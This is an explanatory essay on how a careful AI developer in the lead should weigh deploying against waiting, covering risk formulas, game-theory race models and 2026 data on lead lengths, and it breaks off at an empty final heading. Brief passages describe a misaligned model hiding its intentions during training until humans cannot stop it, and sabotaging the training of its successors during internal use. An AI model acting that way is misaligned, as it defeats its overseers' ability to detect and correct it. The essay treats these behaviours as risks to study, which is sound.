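# What a careful developer should do if it builds powerful AI first

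## The choice facing a careful developer in the lead

The AI deployment problem is the question of when and how to build and use powerful AI, given that nobody can be sure how safe it is or how close other developers are to building their own. The problem is hardest for a developer that takes the dangers seriously and is ahead. Hurrying could cause a global catastrophe, but waiting may let someone else build an equally dangerous system with fewer precautions.

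Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, compares AI development to a race in which anyone who moves too fast may step on a mine big enough to endanger all the racers. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had funded much of the early work on AI risk. He divides developers into cautious and incautious ones. Here, a careful developer is a company or state project that takes the risk of catastrophe from its own AI seriously and will make sacrifices to reduce it. A reckless developer would build or deploy dangerous AI without adequate precautions. A developer's lead is the time its nearest rival needs to catch up. The developer spends that lead when it slows its capabilities work to do safety work and lets the rival close in.

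Karnofsky hopes that careful developers will together stay strong enough to keep reckless ones from deploying dangerous systems, or to keep those systems from doing catastrophic harm. He therefore doubts that a careful developer should simply abstain. If all the careful developers did, the reckless ones would probably have the most powerful systems.

### Three premises

The problem exists only if powerful AI is coming fairly soon, there is a serious risk that it will act in ways its developers didn't intend, and that risk is hard to measure.

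Karnofsky claimed only that AI able to automate everything humans do to advance science and technology could arrive this century. Expected timelines have since become much shorter. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their own unreleased systems, reports that AI companies and independent experts think AI may match or surpass human capabilities by 2030. Part of the reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same work better. If that loop starts, a lead of a few months might widen by itself. Being first would then matter more, and a careful developer would give up more with each month of delay.

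The risk in the second premise is misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Karnofsky thinks there is a significant chance that such systems could defeat humanity, and that making them safe could take a lot of extra effort. The extra time, money or lost performance is called the safety tax. Even a small safety tax can decide a close race. Suppose a system takes 20 months to build and safety work adds 10 per cent. The careful developer finishes in month 22, but a rival that starts a month later and skips the safety work finishes in month 21. Karnofsky uses the same 10 per cent figure and still finds the situation nerve-wracking, because so many players could try to build such a system without the extra work.

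The third premise, which Karnofsky calls ambiguity, does the most to make the choice hard. When an AI system behaves badly in training, its developers penalise the behaviour until it stops. The system may have learned to behave well, or it may have learned to hide what it would do and act only once humans can no longer stop it. From outside, the two results look the same. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who learned how his daughters would treat him only once he had handed them his power. Good sales and a clean record are therefore weak evidence about catastrophic risk, since making a system safe enough to sell may be a different and much smaller job than making it safe when it has the chance to take control.

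The dilemma would ease if any one of its premises were false. A developer with decades to spare could wait. If misalignment were unlikely, it could go ahead. If there were a reliable test for dangerous systems, a careful developer could run it and show the result to rivals and governments who doubted the danger.

### Danger before release

A developer can deploy a model externally, by offering it to outsiders, or internally, by using it within the company. Internal deployment comes first and matters at least as much here. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, points out that company safety policies have concentrated on tests before public release, like crash tests for cars. Crash tests suit a product whose main danger is to the customer, but a powerful model can do harm before it has any customers.

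A company places unusual trust in a model it uses internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists AI research, producing training data, evaluating other models and safety research among the sensitive internal uses. A misaligned model doing this work could corrupt the training of its successors. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of sabotage among the main harms, along with misuse by staff and theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can remove its safeguards with further training.

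Companies can use a model internally for months before releasing it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it in 2023. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview running internally from 24 February 2026 and announced it six weeks later, on 7 April. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to grow more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because a release would help competitors. This would widen the gap between the models companies have and those the public sees.

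Keeping a model off the market is only a partial form of waiting, because a company that withholds its model but lets it write training code has already accepted a good share of the risk. The leader also cannot be sure how large its lead is, since its rivals keep their best models private too.

### Three ways to fail

The most obvious failure is that the leader's own system causes the harm. Good intentions don't prevent this, and being in the lead makes it more likely in one respect, because the leader reaches each new level of capability before anyone else has learned what goes wrong there.

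A leader can also fail by setting off a race or speeding one up. Karnofsky describes two companies that would both love to go slowly but hurry because each fears the other will get there first. Releasing information can also speed up a race. An impressive demonstration warns the world about what AI can do, but it also shows less careful developers what to aim for. Karnofsky therefore wants developers to share safety techniques widely and to guard anything that would help a rival build the system, though he admits that much of what a developer knows falls into both groups.

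The developer could also lose its lead before it has used it to make AI safer. Theft of the weights can end a lead overnight. Perhaps more often, a developer would use up its lead working on products and more capable models, intending to work on safety later, when the stakes are higher. Slowing down isn't enough either, because a developer that pauses without knowing which safety work it wants done loses its lead and makes little progress on safety.

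Reducing the risk of one of these failures raises the risk of another, so "be careful" is poor advice by itself. Moving slowly helps the leader avoid its own mistakes but can use up its lead, while moving fast protects the lead but alarms rivals.

### The arithmetic of waiting

In a footnote, Karnofsky gives the rule that should, in theory, settle the matter: a developer should deploy a system if not deploying it is riskier than deploying it. He gives no numbers, so the ones below are invented to show how the rule works.

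Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe if the leader deploys now. Waiting gives it time for safety work, which lowers the risk from its own system to *b*. But while it waits, a reckless rival may get there first. Call the chance of that *q*, and the chance of catastrophe if it happens *r*. Then:

Risk of deploying now = *a*

Risk of waiting = (1 − *q*)*b* + *qr*

Suppose *a* is 0.10, *b* is 0.04 and *r* is 0.30. If the rival has a 20 per cent chance of getting there first, waiting carries a risk of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.092, slightly below the 0.10 risk of deploying now, so the leader should wait. If the rival's chance is 30 per cent, waiting carries a risk of 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.118, and the leader should deploy, even though its system is two and a half times as dangerous as it would be after waiting. The two risks are equal when *q*, the rival's chance of getting there first,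 is (*a* − *b*)/(*r* − *b*), here about 0.23.

The leader also has to choose how long to wait. Suppose it has waited until *q* is 0.20 and *b* is 0.04, and one more month would raise *q* to 0.25. That month is worth waiting only if it lowers *b*, the risk from the leader's own system, to below about 0.023, close to half of what it was. Early months of safety work may well achieve that much, but later ones may not if the easy improvements come first.

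The formula favours haste because it assumes that the rival's threat ends once the leader has deployed. This can be true only if the leader's system protects the world, for instance by finding and repairing security holes before a dangerous system exploits them. Using a powerful but sufficiently safe AI in this way is called defensive deployment. If the system gives no protection at all and *q* = 0.3, a leader that deploys now faces the rival's risk on top of its own, for a total of 0.181, compared with 0.118 if it waits. A leader that wants to hurry for safety's sake should therefore explain how its system would reduce the rival's threat, as well as why it expects a more dangerous rival.

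The chance *q* can also be changed. Anything that slows the rivals too, such as regulation or an agreement, lowers it and makes waiting the better choice. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published on the same day as Karnofsky's piece, objected to the habit of responding to a feared machine by building a safer one sooner. She suggested that one could also try to prevent such machines from being built, at least while it is unclear how dangerous they are. Karnofsky also wants monitoring and deals between developers, so he and Grace disagree less than they seem to. They differ mostly on how much of the rivals' speed a careful developer should take as given.

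### A biased judge

In practice, the leader will have to supply the numbers itself, and its money and prestige depend on the answer. When Karnofsky gave the rule, he warned that it would be easy to lean towards "My systems are safer than others'; I should go for it."

A small bias can make the leader deploy when waiting is safer, as it is in the earlier case where *q* is 0.20. If the leader underestimates the danger of its own system by a fifth, both now and after safety work, the risk appears to be 0.080 from deploying and 0.086 from waiting, so it deploys. It makes the same mistake if it judges its own system correctly but puts the rival's danger at 0.35 instead of 0.30. Nobody could measure any of these quantities precisely enough to catch such errors. Among several developers making honest but imperfect estimates, the first to deploy will tend to be one whose estimates were too optimistic.

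Evidence from Anthropic, which does take these risks seriously, suggests the worry is more than theoretical. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* examines the rewritten safety policy that the company adopted in February 2026. Under the old policy, finding that a model had reached one of the higher capability thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason to avoid that conclusion. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025, led the rewriting. He has said that he felt this pressure, though he does not think it led to unreasonable decisions. GovAI reports that Anthropic also justified the change by arguing that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. That may well be right, but any company in the lead would like to believe it.

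Outside review helps expose weaknesses in a developer's reasoning about risk. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the wording of the questions. METR also thought the argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully. This doesn't prove that the conclusion was wrong or that self-interest caused the weaknesses, but including the missing possibility would have made the risk look larger.

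The law still leaves the judgement to the developer. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to describe how they manage risks from internal use and to follow that plan. As Delaney and colleagues note, it sets no minimum standard for the plan.

The following cases help fill in what the formula leaves open. A game-theory model comes first because it isolates how the size of a lead changes a developer's reasons for caution. The record of leads in AI then gives some idea of how long a leader can expect to stay ahead, and the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 shows how a real government acted when it alone had a weapon its rival was racing to build. Two scenarios, about the fictional companies Magma and OpenBrain, follow a leader's decisions in detail, including the measures Karnofsky thinks it should take. The section then turns to proposals to use a lead to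 stop every rival, and a much more modest plan to devote a few months of it to safety. The remaining cases concern choices that developers have begun to face: Anthropic's withholding of Claude Mythos Preview, its decision to slow down in 2026, and the prospects for an agreement under which rivals slow down together.

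## A game-theory model of how a lead affects caution

Karnofsky's rule treats the chance that a rival builds powerful AI first as fixed. In a race, though, that chance depends on how many precautions each developer skips, and each developer decides this partly by guessing what the others will do. Game theory is the study of choices that depend on one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, applied it to AI. Later researchers still compare their models with the one in this report.

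In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first and ends the race. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.3, so it loses to a team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 0.5. The less capable team's victory raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent.

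Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who builds the AI, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

### How much safety a lead can buy

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and one is ahead by Δ. (Δ measures the lead in capability here, not in months.) The leader chooses safety level *s*. The trailing team can overtake only by choosing a safety level slightly below *s* − Δ, because it has to make up for its lower capability by taking fewer precautions. Overtaking is then worth almost *s* − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking pays when

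*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore be as safe as Δ/*e* without giving its rival a reason to overtake. Since safety can't exceed 1, the leader chooses

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

This matches the paper's result. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach a Nash equilibrium step by step, each trimming its precautions in response to the other. At that equilibrium, neither team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

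With a lead of 0.1 and the maximum enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.1, which means a 90 per cent chance of disaster. With the same lead, the safety level rises to 0.5 at an enmity of 0.2, and the leader can be completely safe once enmity is 0.1 or less. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.7 at an enmity of 0.2, the trailing team would overtake, because its expected payoff would be almost 0.6 from overtaking and 0.56 from conceding. If the leader chooses 0.5, the trailing team expects 0.4 either way, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

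When enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead gives up exactly that 0.1 for safety. With the same lead but an enmity of 0.2, it gives up 0.5. It can do this because its rival would have to build a more dangerous AI to win, and doesn't want victory enough to do so.

That restraint disappears if the rival is reckless. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team understands the danger, but their scoring rule also covers a team that doesn't. A rival that takes no precautions has a safety level of 0, so a leader that is 0.1 ahead must keep its own safety level at about 0.1 to stay in front. Lower enmity no longer helps, because the leader would still rather win, with a 90 per cent chance of disaster, than concede and make disaster certain. A careful developer that is right about its rival can therefore have a defensible reason to take terrible risks.

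### Enmity, the number of teams and information

To find the overall danger, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race. When it is small, a team can gain more by skipping precautions. The paper compares three conditions: teams know nobody's capability, including their own; they know only their own; or they know everyone's. With µ set at 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

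| Teams | Enmity | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every condition. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. A pledge to assist a rival could work the same way, by making the rival's victory less harmful to the loser.

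Extra teams usually increase the danger, because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a large field is seldom weak.

More surprisingly, information makes teams more reckless when the race is close. A team that knows nothing can't tell whether skipping a few precautions would change the result. If it lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by only ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, but the cut also adds ε to the risk in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives a safety level of µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. But if the team learns that a rival is just behind, the same small cut could decide the race.

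The paper's abstract says that more information means more danger, but the results vary. In the table, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 are safer when they know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster is 42 per cent when they know everyone's capability and 33 per cent when they know only their own. A developer can't conclude from this model that it should always hide its progress.

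Part of the problem is that the slightest advantage guarantees a win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models less decisive races, in which a small advantage only improves the odds. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may then discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety sharply. On balance, public information is less dangerous than private information, except in very decisive races. Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that a developer who overestimates a rival may put too much into capability. In the two-team example with an enmity of 0.2, a leader that is 0.1 ahead but thinks it is only 0.05 ahead would choose a safety level of 0.25 instead of 0.5.

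### Where the assumptions matter

The model has one winner, and only the winner's safety affects the risk of disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that it also gives every firm a payoff of zero after a disaster, as if the harm fell on all of them equally. These assumptions fit a race in which the first powerful AI determines the outcome better than they fit ordinary competition, where a second company can deploy its own dangerous system a month after the leader.

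The model also assumes that developers know the safety tax exactly, with each unit of safety reducing capability by one unit. Real developers don't know how much capability they will lose or, because of Karnofsky's King Lear problem, how much safety they have gained.

Some safety work also makes a product better. Customers want a system that follows instructions reliably, so a company has a commercial reason to work on that even in a close race. The game-theory model applies to the rest of safety work, such as months of extra testing for dangers no customer has noticed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a company that delays a release for more tests and risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

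Finally, somebody always builds the AI in this model, and each team chooses only once, so no team can wait to see what a rival does and then reconsider. Later models that relax this assumption reach different conclusions about leads and safety research.

### When a larger lead makes a race more dangerous

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead never makes the leader less safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper on races between states, finds that a gap can be more dangerous than a tie. Its model has two states, each with a knowledge level from 1 to 3 that rises by chance. In each period, a state can wait or deploy. A state at level 2 can deploy either its most powerful technology or a weaker version that it understands better and is less likely to cause a disaster. At level 3, the technology is completely safe.

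A state stuck at level 1 has no such choice. To deploy, it has to use technology at the limit of its understanding. In one of the paper's illustrations, this carries an 11 per cent chance of disaster, while a state at level 2 can deploy something equally powerful with a 1 per cent chance. A trailing state that badly wants to avoid losing, and has a fair chance of winning with its current technology, may gamble now even though it could make the same attempt much more safely if it caught up. The leader may respond by taking more risk itself, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster.

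The gap is safer than the tie if enmity is moderate, or if the trailing state's technology is too weak to win. The most dangerous rival is therefore far enough behind to be desperate but close enough to have a chance. In AI, this could be a company that hands its research to a barely tested model because it expects to lose otherwise. A leader facing such a rival might make the world safer by getting much further ahead, or by letting the rival catch up. Stafford and colleagues warn against using this as a general rule, and think that reducing enmity may be better. The leads in their model are also whole steps, so a company can't use it to work out how many months of lead are too few.

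A little experimental evidence suggests that falling behind encourages risk. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people repeatedly choose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. The unsafe move also gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or drawing. Participants chose the unsafe move more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead.

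This is weak support, though. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether higher risk made people more careful and whether attitudes to risk predicted their choices, and neither prediction held up. They found the effect of race position in a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, where it was barely significant in one version (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The evidence was clearer that people took more risks right after their opponent did. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

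### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

In the older model, reducing the capability a developer must give up for safety can only help. If each unit of safety required giving up *k* units of capability, the leader would choose a safety level of Δ/(*ke*), up to a maximum of 1, so halving *k* would double its safety level, within that limit. Stafford and colleagues reach a different result because the states in their model can hold back, and the states do so partly because the technology is dangerous.

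In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful technology carries a risk of more than about 20 per cent each time a state deploys it, both states wait, and if the trailing state catches up, they deploy only the weaker and safer version. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, both deploy the most powerful technology they have, whatever their position. If safety research lowers the risk per deployment from 21 to 16 per cent, the states stop holding back, and the total chance of disaster in this example rises from about 4 per cent to about 17 per cent.

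Further safety improvements would lower the total risk again, because the states would already have given up all restraint. When enmity is high, the states are more willing to deploy dangerous technology anyway, so safety research is more likely to reduce the total risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing a small safety advance until they have a larger one, or work on making a less powerful version safer.

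This complicates Karnofsky's advice to share safety techniques widely. Sharing makes sense if the rival is reckless and will deploy in any case, but if fear is holding the rival back, a partial fix could be enough to persuade it to deploy. The leader needs to know which kind of rival it has, and the rival has reasons to mislead it.

### When rivals can respond to each other

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, if the leader becomes safer, the trailing team may use the opportunity to overtake it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) offer a more hopeful possibility in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. They model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. A firm that can credibly commit to going slowly leads its rivals to slow down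 too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, but it is hard to make such a commitment credible.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a certain number of firms, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Each would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds that a larger shared catastrophe need not deter anyone if being first matters enough. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that competition can also cause delay, because firms may hold back to learn from a rival's experiments. This leaves the first firm to discover the dangers for everyone else.

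Whether a leader should use up its lead by being cautious depends heavily on what its rival will do after catching up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing themselves is. In between, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the firms may be stuck racing even though each would prefer to pace itself.

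One of the paper's examples falls in this middle range. The leader is slightly ahead of its rival and level with safety research. If it races from the start, its future profits are worth about 0.345, on a scale where its initial rate of profit is 1. If it slows to the speed of safety research, it gets about 0.370 if the rival does the same after catching up, and 0.340 if the rival keeps racing. Slowing down therefore gains the leader much more if the rival reciprocates than it loses if the rival doesn't.

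If capabilities are already far beyond what safety research can handle, the leader in this model never slows down. It would give up growth and its lead during a long pause, and its existing system would stay dangerous throughout. A leader that plans to slow down later may therefore no longer want to when the time comes. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because the leader gains less by outrunning it. The result differs from the one in *Safety Not Guaranteed* partly because safety research keeps advancing in this model, so firms that match its speed can keep growing without risk.

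Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and a new model stays hidden for six months. A firm that secretly returns to full speed can then gain three months' worth of full-speed work before its rival notices. In the middle range of danger, if models stay hidden long enough, this cheating becomes worthwhile and firms stop pacing themselves. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator follow a company's internal progress. Information about rivals helps here because each firm can respond to cheating, which is impossible when everyone chooses only once.

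Better monitoring can still backfire when firms doubt each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which stopping is permanent and each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is very low, both race until disaster. If it is somewhat higher, they may stop together at an agreed moment, but each is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Faster detection shortens that wait, which strengthens the temptation and can destroy the agreement. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection is faster still, because a rational rival will then notice and follow almost at once.

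## How long leads in AI last and how they are lost

Armstrong and colleagues measure a lead in units of capability, but a developer deciding whether it has time for two months of extra safety testing needs to know its lead in months. To estimate that, researchers place models on a single scale of capability and compare the dates when different developers reached the same level.

### Turning a gap in scores into months

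One such scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI). A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, so Epoch fits a curve for each benchmark that links a model's overall capability to its expected score. Easy tests separate the weaker models and hard tests separate the stronger ones, so together they cover years of progress. The units mean little by themselves, but for comparison, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores about 159.

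A trailing model's lag is the time between its release and the earliest date on which a leading model scored at least as well. In Epoch AI's data from the summer of 2026, the highest-scoring Chinese model is Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May with a score of 153.2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.4 the previous November, which puts China six months behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies the same rule to a different index.

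This method measures how long ago the leader was where the rival is now, but a careful developer wants to know how long the rival will take to reach the leader's present position. The two are equal only if the rival makes the same progress as quickly as the leader did.

The scores are also imprecise. Epoch's confidence interval for Qwen3.7-Max runs from about 151 to 160. If the true value is at the top of that range, and the American scores are right, the lag shrinks from six months to less than one, because OpenAI first passed 160 in late April. Scores can change after publication as well. Epoch first put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and later at 169, a shift as large as many of the gaps between companies.

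### The size of recent leads

GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

By the autumn of 2026 the top American developers were very close. In late October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported index scores of 169 for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 166 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A Google model from early September had scored 157, so Google closed most of its gap with one release. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174. About a week later Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes these two models as the top of the index.

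Each company decides when to release a finished model, so a week between releases doesn't mean that OpenAI was a week behind. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" when he explained a six-week training delay. He was arguing that the delay was a real sacrifice, and a small lead would make it a greater one, but nothing in the public scores suggests that the gap is larger.

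Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are further behind. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and about 7 points, but the change is too small to establish a trend. Epoch compares the 8-point gap with the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A developer four months behind by date could therefore need eight months to catch up if it moved at OpenAI's pace over that period.

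The lag also depends on the skill. Mantell and Stewart report that in October the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a British government institute's estimate of four to seven months.

| Comparison | Lag | Date | Source |
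|---|---|---|---|
| Top two American developers | About a week between releases | November 2026 | Hong |
| Open-weight behind closed, overall | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Mantell and Stewart |
| China behind the United States, overall | 6 months | May 2026 | Epoch AI |

Even the order of the American companies depends on the subject. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra holds the record in mathematics but is three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), Astra's successor came first on a benchmark of commercially valuable work but again did badly at software engineering. It ranked second on the Artificial Analysis index (2026).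 If AI starts to drive AI research, a lead in the skills that research needs will matter more than a lead in average performance.

A developer also can't tell from a lead in months how far its rivals are from building something dangerous. The model GLM-5.3, for example, was half a year behind the leaders. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used it to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

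### Leads that the public can't see

These figures leave out models that companies use only internally. By release date, OpenAI reached a score of about 161 first, with GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, and Anthropic followed nearly seven weeks later with Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic describes Fable 5 as a "Mythos-class" model, and it had been running an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally since 24 February, eight weeks before OpenAI's release. OpenAI was probably using its own model internally before April too, so we can't tell from the release dates which company was ahead.

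The hidden part of a lead can also grow suddenly. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes its title from its estimate of the jump in capability that came with Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and interviewed the people involved to check that AI had not contributed much. It withheld the details because they could help other developers. If that account is right, a few good ideas put Anthropic many months ahead of the previous trend before anyone outside knew.

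A leader sees its own best model but only its rivals' released ones, which tends to make its lead look larger than it is. For the same reason, its rivals underestimate how far behind they are. Emery-Xu and colleagues' work suggests that errors like these can change how much safety work a developer thinks it can do and still compete.

### Copying a released model

Once a company sells access to a model, a rival can ask it millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. This saves the rival much of the trial and error, because the answers already show what good work looks like.

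In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These figures don't show how much of the companies' progress came from copying. All three also employ capable researchers, and Anthropic has an interest in blaming theft for how close its competitors are.

Claude Fable 5 has a safeguard against distillation, and Anthropic keeps its mechanism secret so that nobody can work around it. The software engineer Addy Osmani accepts this reason but complains that the system may handle an honest user's request more cautiously without telling them. Such a safeguard has to distinguish a rival collecting training data from a customer who asks many questions, and their requests can look much the same.

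Withholding the model stops distillation completely, but the company loses the revenue from selling it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that more revenue lets a company buy more computing power to build better models. He puts Anthropic's recent revenue growth at about tenfold a year and OpenAI's at three- to fourfold. A company that holds back its best model to protect its lead may lose some of the income it would have used to extend that lead.

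### Theft, leaks and departures

A rival that steals the leader's weights catches up at once, but it still needs enough chips to run the model, and it doesn't automatically learn how to build the next one. The second limit weakens as models get better at AI research, because a stolen model could help build its own successor. The scenario *AI 2027* includes a theft of this kind. A milder, real case occurred in 2023, when Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model and someone posted them publicly about a week later. LLaMA was not the world's most capable model, and Meta was already sharing it, so the leak did little to shorten any lead, but it shows how quickly weights can spread once many people have them.

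Research ideas are much smaller than model weights and in some ways more useful. A trick that halves the computing power needed for training may take only a short conversation to explain, and a rival can apply it to every later model. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. Insiders can take more. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking thousands of pages about the company's AI technology. The Soviet Union also used informants to speed up its work on the atomic bomb.

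Most employees who leave break no law and take no files, but they know which approaches worked and which failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it now shares the top of the index with OpenAI. The founders' knowledge can't explain all of that, because Anthropic has also raised its own money and hired its own researchers. Still, a careful leader in a dispute with its employees over safety, as OpenAI was with some of its staff, probably has more reason than any other company to worry about departures.

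### Showing what is possible

A rival can also learn from success without seeing how the leader achieved it. When OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, it showed that training a model to reason at length before answering could work, but it hid the full reasoning. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, and Epoch AI describes it as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek may already have been working on similar ideas, so it is unclear how much time OpenAI's demonstration saved it, but the demonstration at least showed that the approach was worth funding. Karnofsky warned about impressive demonstrations because of this danger.

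Rivals sometimes reach the same result without first seeing it demonstrated. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, requires exponential time to solve, and many results in theoretical computer science depended on it. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation that its AI had found, as the *New York Times* reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

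A famous open problem is an obvious target, so companies may discover the same training methods less often than this near-tie suggests. But they also share many targets in training, such as making it cheaper and building models that can work for longer without help. If two companies have equally capable AI and give it the same problem, secrecy may protect an answer for only a few days, because good security makes theft harder but can't stop a rival from finding the answer independently.

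### AI that speeds up AI research

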